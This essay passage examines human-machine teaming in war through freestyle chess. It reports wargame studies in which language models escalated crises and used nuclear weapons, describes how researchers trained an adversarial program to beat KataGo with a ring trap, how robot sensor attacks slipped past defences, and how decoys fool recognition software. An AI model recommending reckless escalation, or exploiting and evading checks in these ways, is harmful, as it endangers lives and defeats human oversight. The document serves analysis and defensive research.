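4. When bread becomes cheaper, people want more butter. Likewise, more predictions create more demand for good data and sound judgement, without which the predictions are useless.
5. In war, data are unreliable and judgement is difficult.

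Conclusion: armed forces that rely more on AI will need more from their people.

Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend human-machine teaming mainly where data are plentiful but judgement is hard, as in intelligence and planning. They expect machines to take over where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics. They expect people to keep an advantage where data are scarce and the goal is hard to define, as in strategy and command. Where the goal is clear but the data are poor, as in some targeting, they consider automation possible but risky.

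Chess has plentiful data and a perfectly clear goal, so this scheme groups it with logistics. The scheme fits what happened to centaurs after 2005 fairly well. It also implies that chess is weak evidence for human-machine teaming in war, since humans would be useful in war for a reason that does not exist in chess.

Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge an important exception. If people can specify in advance what to do in each situation, one act of judgement can govern thousands of automated decisions. The demand for judgement then rises at headquarters and falls at the front.

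### Hold or strike

Suppose a commander is guarding a port with anti-ship missiles. Several ships approach at night. They may be an enemy landing force or civilian ferries, and she must decide whether to fire.

Much of her problem resembles a game. Identifying the ships from radar tracks and radio signals is like guessing the ranks of hidden pieces in Stratego. Estimating whether the missiles will hit, and whether the port would fall if she held fire, is like working out where a move leads. A machine with good data and an accurate simulator could probably do both better than she could. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the ships are hostile.

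That number doesn't tell her what to do. If she holds and the ships are hostile, she loses the port. If she fires and they are ferries, she kills civilians. Let *p* be the chance that the ships are hostile, *A* the harm of losing the port and *C* the harm of sinking the ferries. Assuming that firing would save the port, she should fire if

*pA* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*A* + *C*). If sinking the ferries would be four times as bad as losing the port, she should fire at anything above 80%, so she fires. If it would be twenty times as bad, she needs more than 95%, so she holds. The data and the prediction are the same in both cases. No amount of practice against a simulator could tell the machine which ratio is right, because somebody has to put the ratio into the simulator before the practice starts. In chess the rules settle this by making the king worth more than everything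 else on the board.

The example also shows a limit to Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. If better sensors raise the machine's estimate to 99%, the commander should fire at either ratio, and the disagreement about values no longer affects the decision. Better prediction can therefore make a particular judgement less important. It makes judgement more valuable overall only if it also creates new decisions in which values still matter. That may well happen in war, but economics does not guarantee it.

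The example also doesn't show that the commander has to be present. Her government could choose the ratio in peacetime and let the machine apply it. Work's list of naval targets for an autonomous weapon was this kind of instruction, with no human making the final choice.

Now suppose one of the ships radios that it is carrying a delegation to discuss surrender. The machine can estimate whether this is true. But if the standing orders don't cover surrender talks, someone must decide whether a chance to end the war is worth risking the port. That decision depends on what the government wants from the war, not just on skill at the game, so a person who understands those aims can help if there is time to ask.

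### Can language models supply the judgement?

Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind machines that predict. A language model can also recommend what to do in an unfamiliar situation described in ordinary words, without needing a simulator. If its recommendations reflected sound and stable values, a government might need people as little for judgement as for calculation. Researchers have been testing such models in wargames since about 2024, and the results so far give little reason to hand judgement over to them.

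In early tests, language models tended to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one test in which five models faced a simulated 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. None of the models de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they escalated.

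*Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 214 national security experts, in teams, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Telling the models what sort of people were on the team made no significant difference, even when the players were described as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", and this result matters more for the question of judgement. Pacifists and sociopaths value the outcomes of a war very differently, so a model that gives the same answer for both is not using the values it has been given.

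Tests of newer models have not settled the question. Payne ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing.

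These rates look less extreme given that the games averaged nearly 16 turns. A model with a 7% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about two-thirds of 15-turn games. Payne's finding about deadlines is harder to explain. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and seldom used nuclear weapons. In scenarios with a deadline, it won six out of eight and used them every time. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

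It is also unclear whether the models judged badly or played well under the rules they were given. In Payne's simulation every game had a winner, and a model that was behind at the deadline lost. A player who is behind and cares only about winning should therefore try anything before the last turn, just as a losing chess player gambles on a wild attack. A real leader would have to live in the country afterwards. Human players might have behaved similarly under these rules, but Payne's games didn't include any. If the models were only trying to win under the rules, they had been given the wrong objective, which strengthens the case for having a person define winning.

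In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for advice rather than having them compete. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied the country and the wording, then put every version to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The choice of supplier could therefore make a nuclear recommendation nearly three times as likely.

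The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on a third of them no option was chosen more than three times out of five. The advice also varied by country. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that advising countries differently may be sensible, and their test cannot show whether it was.

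None of this proves that officers would judge better. Only *Human vs. Machine* compared the models with people, and the models it tested are now old. Experts might also give different answers if asked about the same crisis five times. Newer models may be more consistent, but a model can be consistent and still misjudge the value of a port or a ferry. When two chess engines evaluate a position differently, their programmers can play it out a thousand times to see which was right. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to grade against, so when two models gave different answers about whether to threaten a nuclear strike, they had no comparable way to tell which was right.

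## Does an enemy who deceives make the human more useful or less?

Deception makes the human more useful when it fools the machine but not people, as striped paint on a truck may do. In Go, for example, amateurs avoid a trap that catches programs far stronger than any human, although it took a machine to find the trap. If the deception fools both the human and the machine, as a decoy drone does on radar, the human becomes less useful.

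### What freestyle players could hide

Both sides in a chess game see the true position, so a freestyle team could hide only who it was and what it had prepared. ZackS hid both. Its members, Cramton and Stephen, wrote on ChessBase that they stayed anonymous so that opponents would take them seriously. Some people guessed that Kasparov was on the team.

ZackS won the third game of the final with their backup opening, which they used because Dobrov had spoiled their usual line in the first game. Stephen normally castled on move seven, but he feared that this less common move would make Dobrov stop and think, and perhaps choose a reply they had studied less. They retreated a bishop instead, the standard move, and Dobrov followed the main line into their preparation. When he began spending two or three minutes on each move, they took it as a sign that he no longer knew the line. But his side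 had hidden something too, since ZackS didn't know he had a partner.

These tricks depend on guessing how a person will react. An engine playing by itself can't be lulled by a normal-looking move, but it can be predictable. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, Alvin Alcala was due to play akhtar, which he knew was an automatic engine. According to Ang, Alcala looked up a game akhtar had lost to another entrant and steered for the same opening, with a pawn structure he thought engines handled badly. The engine deviated from the earlier game on move 15, but the same plan still worked and Alcala won. The win is only weak evidence that the preparation mattered, because his entry was rated 124 points higher and, by FIDE's table, would be expected to score about two-thirds of the available points anyway.

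An enemy in war will try to plant decoys, feed false data to the opponent's software and tamper with its code. Neither ZackS nor Alcala could do the equivalent in a chess game. These tactics are also worse than a bluff in Stratego, because a false sensor reading corrupts the evidence that a program would use to guess what is hidden.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated humanoid robot that suggests such attacks are hard to stop. Some AI agents attacked the robot's sensors and motor commands while others wrote defences. With no attack, the robot reached its goal in all 16 runs. Of 40 attacks on an undefended robot, 30 disrupted the mission. The researchers then tested those 30 attacks against defences in 90 runs, and the robot reached its goal in only 11. One defence rejected reports of implausibly fast progress,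 so a later attack faked progress just slow enough to be accepted.

### A trap that superhuman Go programs could not see

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for its weaknesses by training a second program to do nothing but beat it:

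1. They froze KataGo, so that it could not learn from its defeats.
2. The attacking program played it repeatedly and learned only from its own side of the games. When planning, it could look up what KataGo's network would play in any position.
3. The attacker began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The attacker first found a crude weakness. With its search switched off, KataGo could be tricked into passing too early, ending the game while behind on points. The researchers added a rule against this, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched version, the new attacker learned to exploit a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of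 the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the trap from the game records and used it without computer help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of their games. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

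Robert Work warned that algorithms based on old data would face "a thinking adversary". The ring trap supports his main point, that an opponent who studies a fixed algorithm can beat it, however strong it is. But in this case a machine did most of the studying. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

Pelrine and other people did add something, because they understood the trap well enough to adapt it to other programs. The attacking program had trained only against KataGo, and it won 6% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and under 4% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at a setting normally far out of human reach, and others have used the trap against ELF OpenGo and three more programs. Retraining the attacking program against each target might have worked too,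 but that needs a lot of computing time and a copy of the target.

The strength gap between a machine and its human partner is a poor guide to whether the human is still useful when an opponent is looking for the machine's peculiar mistakes. The chess estimates put the rough limit for useful human help at a gap of 400 rating points. KataGo is far more than 400 points stronger than an amateur, yet the amateur avoids a blunder that loses KataGo the game. Nobody seems to have tested a team of KataGo and a person against the attacker. The person would have to overrule KataGo when its estimated chance of winning is 99%, which is much easier for somebody who already knows about the trap.

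### How well the defences held

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trap to the program's training games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own. The table gives the win rate of a new attacker trained against each defence, with the defending program examining about 65,000 positions a move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
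|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the trap | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which defender and attacker each learned to beat the other's latest version | 42% |
| A new program built on a different type of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the same ring trap. The variants look much alike to a person and are no harder to deal with, but the defending programs had not learned the general pattern.

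Each defender soon learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time. A new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender used a low search setting, but in only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a fixed attack is easy to block, and that the difficulty lies in stopping an attacker who can keep looking for new ones. Nobody seems to have published a stronger defence for Go since.

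Results from language models are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training a model against a program that learns to plant malicious instructions in the text the model reads. The model's resistance to such attacks rose fairly steadily, including on tests it had not trained on. But some of the attacking programs settled on a narrow range of tricks, which is a worry if a real enemy tries others.

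### Tyres, stripes and dummies

Russian forces have been trying similar tricks on recognition software since at least 2023, when they began laying old tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on it.

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian lorries painted with zebra stripes and white swirls. A recognition program learns what a lorry looks like from thousands of labelled pictures, hardly any of which show a striped one. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, points out that the paint makes the lorries far more conspicuous to people, so it is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to be looking.

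It is unclear how well the paint works. Drones with thermal cameras can detect engine heat, which stripes do not hide. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told reporters that any one pattern would work only briefly, because developers could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles (Radionavigation Laboratory, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). Russian crews can then repaint. Newdick adds that a drone could even learn to look for stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them. But in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the researcher Branka Marijan warns that software trained too heavily on a pattern may start flagging a logo on a civilian vehicle.

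A person would recognise the same lorry at once, but how much this helps a centaur depends on what the person is asked to do. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), the American-made Hornet drone lets an operator confirm or adjust targets that its software may have picked out, and a spokesperson for Ukraine's defence innovation platform said that a human authorises every strike. Confirming targets catches false alarms but not misses, because nobody asks the operator to confirm a lorry that the software has failed to notice. To spot that lorry, he has to watch the video himself, which he can't do for many drones at once.

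Decoys cause false alarms, so a person who confirms each target has a better chance of catching them. But many decoys fool people as well. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports mannequins placed in trenches, which AI systems or drone pilots might mistake for real soldiers. According to Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (December 2026), Russian troops try to fool human drone operators by leaving dummy launchers in plain view near much better-hidden real ones.

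Ukraine does the same. SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) reports that a Russian drone hit a full-scale model of an F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield in January 2026. United24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, says operators can reportedly steer this type of drone in real time. If someone was steering this one, he did not prevent the mistake, unless he knew the aircraft was a model and struck it anyway.

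Radar decoys give a person even less to judge by. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones along with its armed ones, and according to Ukrinform's *Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*, the two look the same on radar. An officer at the radar screen sees the same blip that the software processes. By late 2024 the decoys made up more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine responded with an interceptor that costs about $2,500, which makes it less important to know which drones are armed.

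### Will AI thicken the fog?

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, expects AI to help armies hide more than it helps them find each other. He first argued this in response to a call for ideas from a national AI commission that Work co-chaired. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that the hider starts with an advantage. He can measure his own launchers and aircraft as closely as he likes to learn exactly what a convincing fake must look like. The finder has to work from data that are noisy, incomplete and possibly false.

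Machine learning makes the fakes easier to produce. In one method, a network generates false examples while another learns to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. This could produce the false radar signature of a missile launcher, or a scene too confusing for people or software to interpret. Geist and Blumenthal call automated systems for planning such deceptions "fog of war machines".

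Geist later wrote a book on the subject, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. In a review of it, Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, sets out two reasons why adding sensors will not lift the fog:

- Some of the data will be wrong, through error or enemy action. To decide what to ignore, the finder needs a theory that does not come from the data, because any data used to check the theory might be false too.
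- Many different situations could have produced the same readings, and the number grows very quickly. Twenty objects that may each be real or fake allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion. In the worst cases, Geist argues, the computing needed to find the true one grows faster than anyone can supply it.

Lin admires the book but notes that the second reason holds only for the worst cases. Ordinary battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. This objection is fair when no one is trying to make the problem harder, but an enemy has good reason to create the worst case and to find out which assumptions the approximation relies on. Other analysts expect AI to help the finder more. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr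 Wang, who think that superintelligent AI could create a temporary opportunity for a disarming strike.

Even if Geist is right, a thicker fog of war doesn't give the human an advantage over the machine. He and Blumenthal wrote that wrong assumptions would mislead both human-machine teams and superintelligent AI. A person may know something the sensors don't pick up, such as that the enemy has too few crews for the launchers on the screen. People with their own sources of information are valuable for this reason, but they lose the advantage if somebody types the fact into the machine.

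### When a second look helps

Suppose an enemy sets out 1,000 decoy launchers during a war. A recognition program mistakes 100 of them for real ones. An officer judging alone would mistake 200, so he is worse at spotting decoys. The army fires only if both the program and the officer judge a target to be real.

If the officer's errors are independent of the program's, he is fooled by a fifth of the 100 decoys that fooled the program, the same share as of any other decoys. He stops the army from firing at the other 80, so it fires at 20 instead of 100, even though he is worse than the program at detecting decoys.

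Now suppose that he looks at the same image as the program, and that decoys that fool one tend to fool the other. He is still fooled by 200 of the 1,000 decoys, but these now include 80 of the 100 that fool the program. He therefore stops only 20, a quarter as many as before, even though his accuracy hasn't changed.

The person checking will also sometimes reject a real launcher. Suppose the program correctly identifies 900 real ones and he wrongly rejects 5% of them, or 45. The last column of the table shows how often his overrides are right. The bottom row is for an enemy who has obtained a copy of the program and tested decoys on it until 900 of the 1,000 pass as real, using tricks that don't work on people.

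| | Decoys that fool the program | Decoys the officer stops | Decoys fired at | Overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 100 | 80 | 20 | 64% |
| Correlated errors | 100 | 20 | 80 | 31% |
| Decoys designed against the program | 900 | 720 | 180 | 94% |

If firing at a decoy is as bad as sparing a real launcher, the officer improves the results in the first row and worsens them in the second. In the third he is indispensable, much as an amateur might be to KataGo. But the army is worse off in that row than in the other two, since it fires at 180 decoys even with his help. And once the enemy learns that officers are recognizing most of his decoys, he will start designing them to fool officers too.

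*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this dependence by subtracting the rate expected by chance from the rate at which both are wrong. With independent errors the result is 0.02 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0, and with correlated errors it is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. The higher the figure, the fewer of the machine's errors a person of given accuracy can catch. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also find that the correlation is a key factor. If the person tends to be right where the machine is wrong, a suitable strategy can guarantee that combining the two improves decisions.

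People and machines seem to make different mistakes with ordinary pictures. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), researchers paired image-recognition programs with people and with one another, then calculated how often at least one partner was right. That is the best score a pair could get by choosing between its two answers, and it was higher for pairs of a person and a program than for any pair of programs. But no real team can always choose the right answer, and nobody had designed the pictures to deceive.

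A human is also only one possible check whose errors are independent of the machine's. Stripes don't disguise a lorry from a thermal camera, which can check every lorry without fatigue. A fair test would compare adding a person with adding a different kind of sensor.

### How a deceived machine misleads its partner

The officer in the example sees the image, but in practice the program may show him only its conclusion, such as a map symbol marked as a launcher. He then has nothing to check it against and repeats the program's error, even if he would have spotted the decoy in a photograph. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which further increases the correlation between their errors and the machine's.

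An enemy can also exploit operators' distrust of the program. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) argues that people base their trust mainly on how well a system performs, so an attack that causes visible mistakes may lead them to stop using it. An enemy might therefore want operators to discover that some of his decoys are fake. If the program keeps mistaking plywood launchers for real ones, its operators may begin to ignore it, even when it finds a real launcher.

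Old tricks still work on people. Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, describes one in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). In January 2025 his side did not know who held a trench, but it knew that the Russians were listening to its radio. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be inside the trench. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to search for him. Maurin thinks that deception should now also target the software that classifies sensor data, but he calls this a proposal, not something he has seen work.

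The Russians who heard the call acted sensibly. The report might have been false, so they sent people to check it in person, which let the drone identify who held the trench.

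## Does combat leave a human time to contribute?

Whether a human has time to contribute depends on the task. An incoming missile or a dogfight leaves a person almost no time to choose. A long-range air fight or a strike on a moving target allows about as much time as a freestyle chess team had for a move or two, and planning allows far more. When the fighting is too fast, people can still write the machine's rules beforehand, but a machine that applies those rules without a human is not a centaur.

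### How long a freestyle team had

At the 2005 time limit of 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, a team had an average of 105 seconds a move in a 40-move game. Some later events were slower. The longest limit listed in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, gave an average of 165 seconds over the same number of moves. The 2004 blitz event allowed about 12 seconds a move.

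Even 105 seconds could be too few in complicated positions, which Cramton and Stephen called their main weakness. They told ChessBase that in one quarter-final game they spent a long time on a single pawn move without reaching a clear conclusion. They had meant to prepare for that opponent's favourite opening but learned who he was only minutes before play began.

A chess player can save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones. In the decisive game of the final, the pair used the time their preparation had saved to test which plans worked, and by move 25 their opponent had caught up on the clock. A missile crew can't save time like this, because each missile has its own deadline, however quickly the crew dealt with the last one. The enemy also doesn't have to wait for a turn.

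A missile at Mach 6, six times the speed of sound, covers 100 km in about 50 seconds. It would travel more than 200 km in the time an average freestyle chess move takes.

### What uses up the time

A military decision has four steps: detecting something, identifying it, choosing what to do and acting. A freestyle team could spend nearly all its time on the choice, because the position was already on the screen and moving a piece took a click. In combat the other three steps also take time, which leaves less for the choice.

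Suppose a radar detects a Mach 6 missile 100 km away. The defenders must hit it at least 20 km out, and their interceptor needs 20 seconds to get there. The missile reaches that point after about 39 seconds, so they must launch within 19. If the software takes five seconds to track and classify the missile, a person has 14 seconds to look at the screen, decide and press a button. If five missiles arrive together, the person has less than three seconds for each.

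| Time available | Tasks | Where a person can fit |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Missile defence, dogfights | Setting rules beforehand, and perhaps a veto |
| Minutes | Long-range air combat, strikes on moving targets | Checking the identification and choosing whether to fire |
| Hours or days | Planning | Every step, including what to aim for |

Robert Work exempted tasks that must be done at machine speed from his case for human-machine teams, so missile defence doesn't count against it. But more tasks can come to require that speed. In his December 2015 speech, Work said that the time air defences have to engage a target was "steadily shrinking". Unlike in a chess tournament, where the organisers set the time limit, an enemy in war can reduce the time available by buying faster missiles or firing more of them at once.

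### Dogfights

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials at Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory in Maryland. Falco, a program built by the small company Heron Systems, won all five simulated dogfights against an F-16 instructor pilot with the call sign Banger. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, the match was over in ten minutes, so each dogfight lasted about as long as one move in freestyle chess.

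Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, or some 1,200 times in a two-minute fight, which is too often for a person to review each adjustment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* puts the program's reactions at the "nanosecond level", but its adjustments were about 100 million nanoseconds apart. Many of Heron's rivals seemed to adjust their controls five times as often, yet they lost to Falco. Heron credited Falco's smoother steering for the wins. Extra speed may not help a program much once it is faster than a person.

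The simulation favored the machine. Falco received perfect information about both aircraft. There were no missiles, and the "gun" was a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide that did damage when it touched the opponent. The simulation also left out the training rule that keeps pilots 500 feet apart. Banger said the rule had become a habit that made him reluctant to fly so close, and that the program exploited this.

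Some conditions favoured Banger, though. He didn't have to endure the g-forces of hard turns, and he could learn from one fight to the next while Falco could not. He survived longer each time. In the last fight he went down to the minimum permitted altitude, which Heron's earlier agents had gone below in almost half their defensive situations. He was looking for a peculiar weakness in the machine, as the amateurs who beat KataGo had done, but Heron had already fixed it.

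Tim Grayson of DARPA called dogfighting a "closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn very well, but he thought machines were still a long way from managing a whole battle. The trial therefore had fixed rules and complete information, like chess, but allowed less time to think. It set a person against a machine, as Deep Blue's match with Kasparov did, so it could not show whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone.

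DARPA and the US Air Force then moved from simulators to a real aircraft, a heavily modified F-16 called the X-62A. Between December 2022 and September 2023 it made 21 test flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. In the last two weeks of testing, AI agents flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour and passes within 2,000 feet, which an aircraft at that speed covers in just over a second.

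Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit to monitor the agents and switch between them, but they never had to take over the flying. Officials declined to say how often the X-62A beat the F-16. The flights are therefore good evidence that software can fly a dogfight safely, but not that it wins.

Since then, progress has mostly come from removing the artificial conditions. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. The agent steered by live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. Intercepting a jet is easier than beating one that fights back, but the agent no longer had Falco's perfect view. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was also flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a switch that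 lets the pilot take control. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the "extreme fog and friction" of modern war.

### Long-range air combat

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-flown mock dogfights as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Combat at that range leaves people more time than a dogfight does. If two fighters 100 km apart fly towards each other at 300 metres a second each, they meet after 167 seconds. They have to fire well before then, so a pilot may have a minute or two to decide whether to shoot, which is too short for a long discussion but close to the time a freestyle player has for a move.

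Saab, the Swedish company that builds the Gripen fighter, compares this kind of combat to playing chess at supersonic speed. In May and June 2025 it flew a Gripen E with an agent made by the German company Helsing. (The agent is called Centaur, but here the name refers to the software alone.) On the third flight, the Gripen E faced a Gripen D with a human crew. According to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), the agent used the aircraft's sensor data, flew the manoeuvres and signalled when the pilot should fire simulated missiles. In some runs the testers cut off data from the command-and-control system to see how the agent would perform.

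If the pilot decides whether to act on the firing cue, the pilot and the AI are a centaur for that decision but not for the flying. Saab's Johan Segertoft said this arrangement frees the pilot's attention for other things. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, said some pilots still had a chance against an AI-supported opponent, "but that will change fast". Saab seems not to have published how many engagements each side won.

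In 2020 the manager of DARPA's dogfighting programme thought even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet. Six years later, Saab said its own agents were ready for operational use. It had been testing them on the Gripen E for about two years, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). A Saab manager estimated that the Swedish air force would need "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them. Saab has an interest in saying so, but its claim rests on flights in a real fighter as well as simulation. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* confirms that an agent controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios after training for millions of simulated hours.

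American drone wingmen divide the work differently. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A, an unmanned jet designed to fly alongside piloted fighters, launched an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, but the drone can then carry out the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters".

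A second model, the YFQ-42, fired the same type of missile from an internal weapons bay in November, again at a digital target (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). The Air Force has ordered both models into production (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). These tests checked the aircraft, the missile and the data link between them, but did not put an operator under the pressure of several real enemies. An operator also can't authorise anything if the enemy cuts the radio link.

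### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that a minute may be of little use to a person who can't check the machine. On the night of 22 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

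Training had taught the operators to react quickly and trust the system. They could see its classification but had little independent evidence to check it against. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped by bringing in more data, even if the operators had thought no harder. But if the object had been a missile aimed at their radar, waiting could have killed them.

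On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White. The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, and recommended giving people more control. The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a theatre with some 60 Patriot units. Each unit could observe many flights, so there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce a few false alarms, and Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the whole campaign.

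### Moving targets and review times

Strikes on moving targets often leave a commander minutes rather than seconds to decide. Suppose a lorry carrying a rocket launcher stops for ten minutes. If finding and identifying it takes two minutes and the strike takes five to arrive, the commander has three minutes to choose, nearly enough time for two moves in freestyle chess. She may not be able to use that time to confer by radio. Work said that Ukrainian commanders had reported concentrated artillery fire within minutes of transmitting.

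Recent reports of AI-assisted targeting describe much shorter reviews. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

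The Israeli army rejected this account. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Nobody seems to have published records showing how long the reviews took or what they involved.

If the 20-second figure is right, the hurry would have come from the demand for targets, not from the enemy's speed. Abraham's sources said that the army often struck suspects at home, so there was usually no launcher about to drive away. Giving each of 37,000 names the 105 seconds of a freestyle move would take about 1,080 hours, which ten analysts working 40-hour weeks could finish in under three weeks. A check that short still would not be a serious investigation of whether to kill somebody, but the army could easily have spent more time on each name.

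Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a US targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per approval from two minutes, slightly longer than a freestyle move, to 45 seconds. These rates don't show how much checking other people had done before the officer saw each target. But they do show that a targeting staff with faster software may be tempted to approve more targets instead of examining each one more closely. Freestyle teams didn't face that temptation, because a faster engine left them with the same clock and they could use the extra speed to search more deeply.

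### Can people decide before the fight?

One response to the shortage of time is to make human judgements earlier. Officers can decide in peacetime which objects a system may attack, in what area and under what conditions, and the machine can apply those rules at its own speed. This doesn't have to reduce the human thought behind each decision. If a team spends 200 hours on rules that later govern 1,000 engagements, that averages 12 minutes per engagement, about seven times as long as a freestyle move. The team can also test the rules in simulation and debate them before combat.

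Engineers are already building aircraft to fly autonomously within limits set by their operators. Ryan reports that, alongside the X-62A's intercepts in April 2026, a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS tested safety rules meant to keep an aircraft within those limits.

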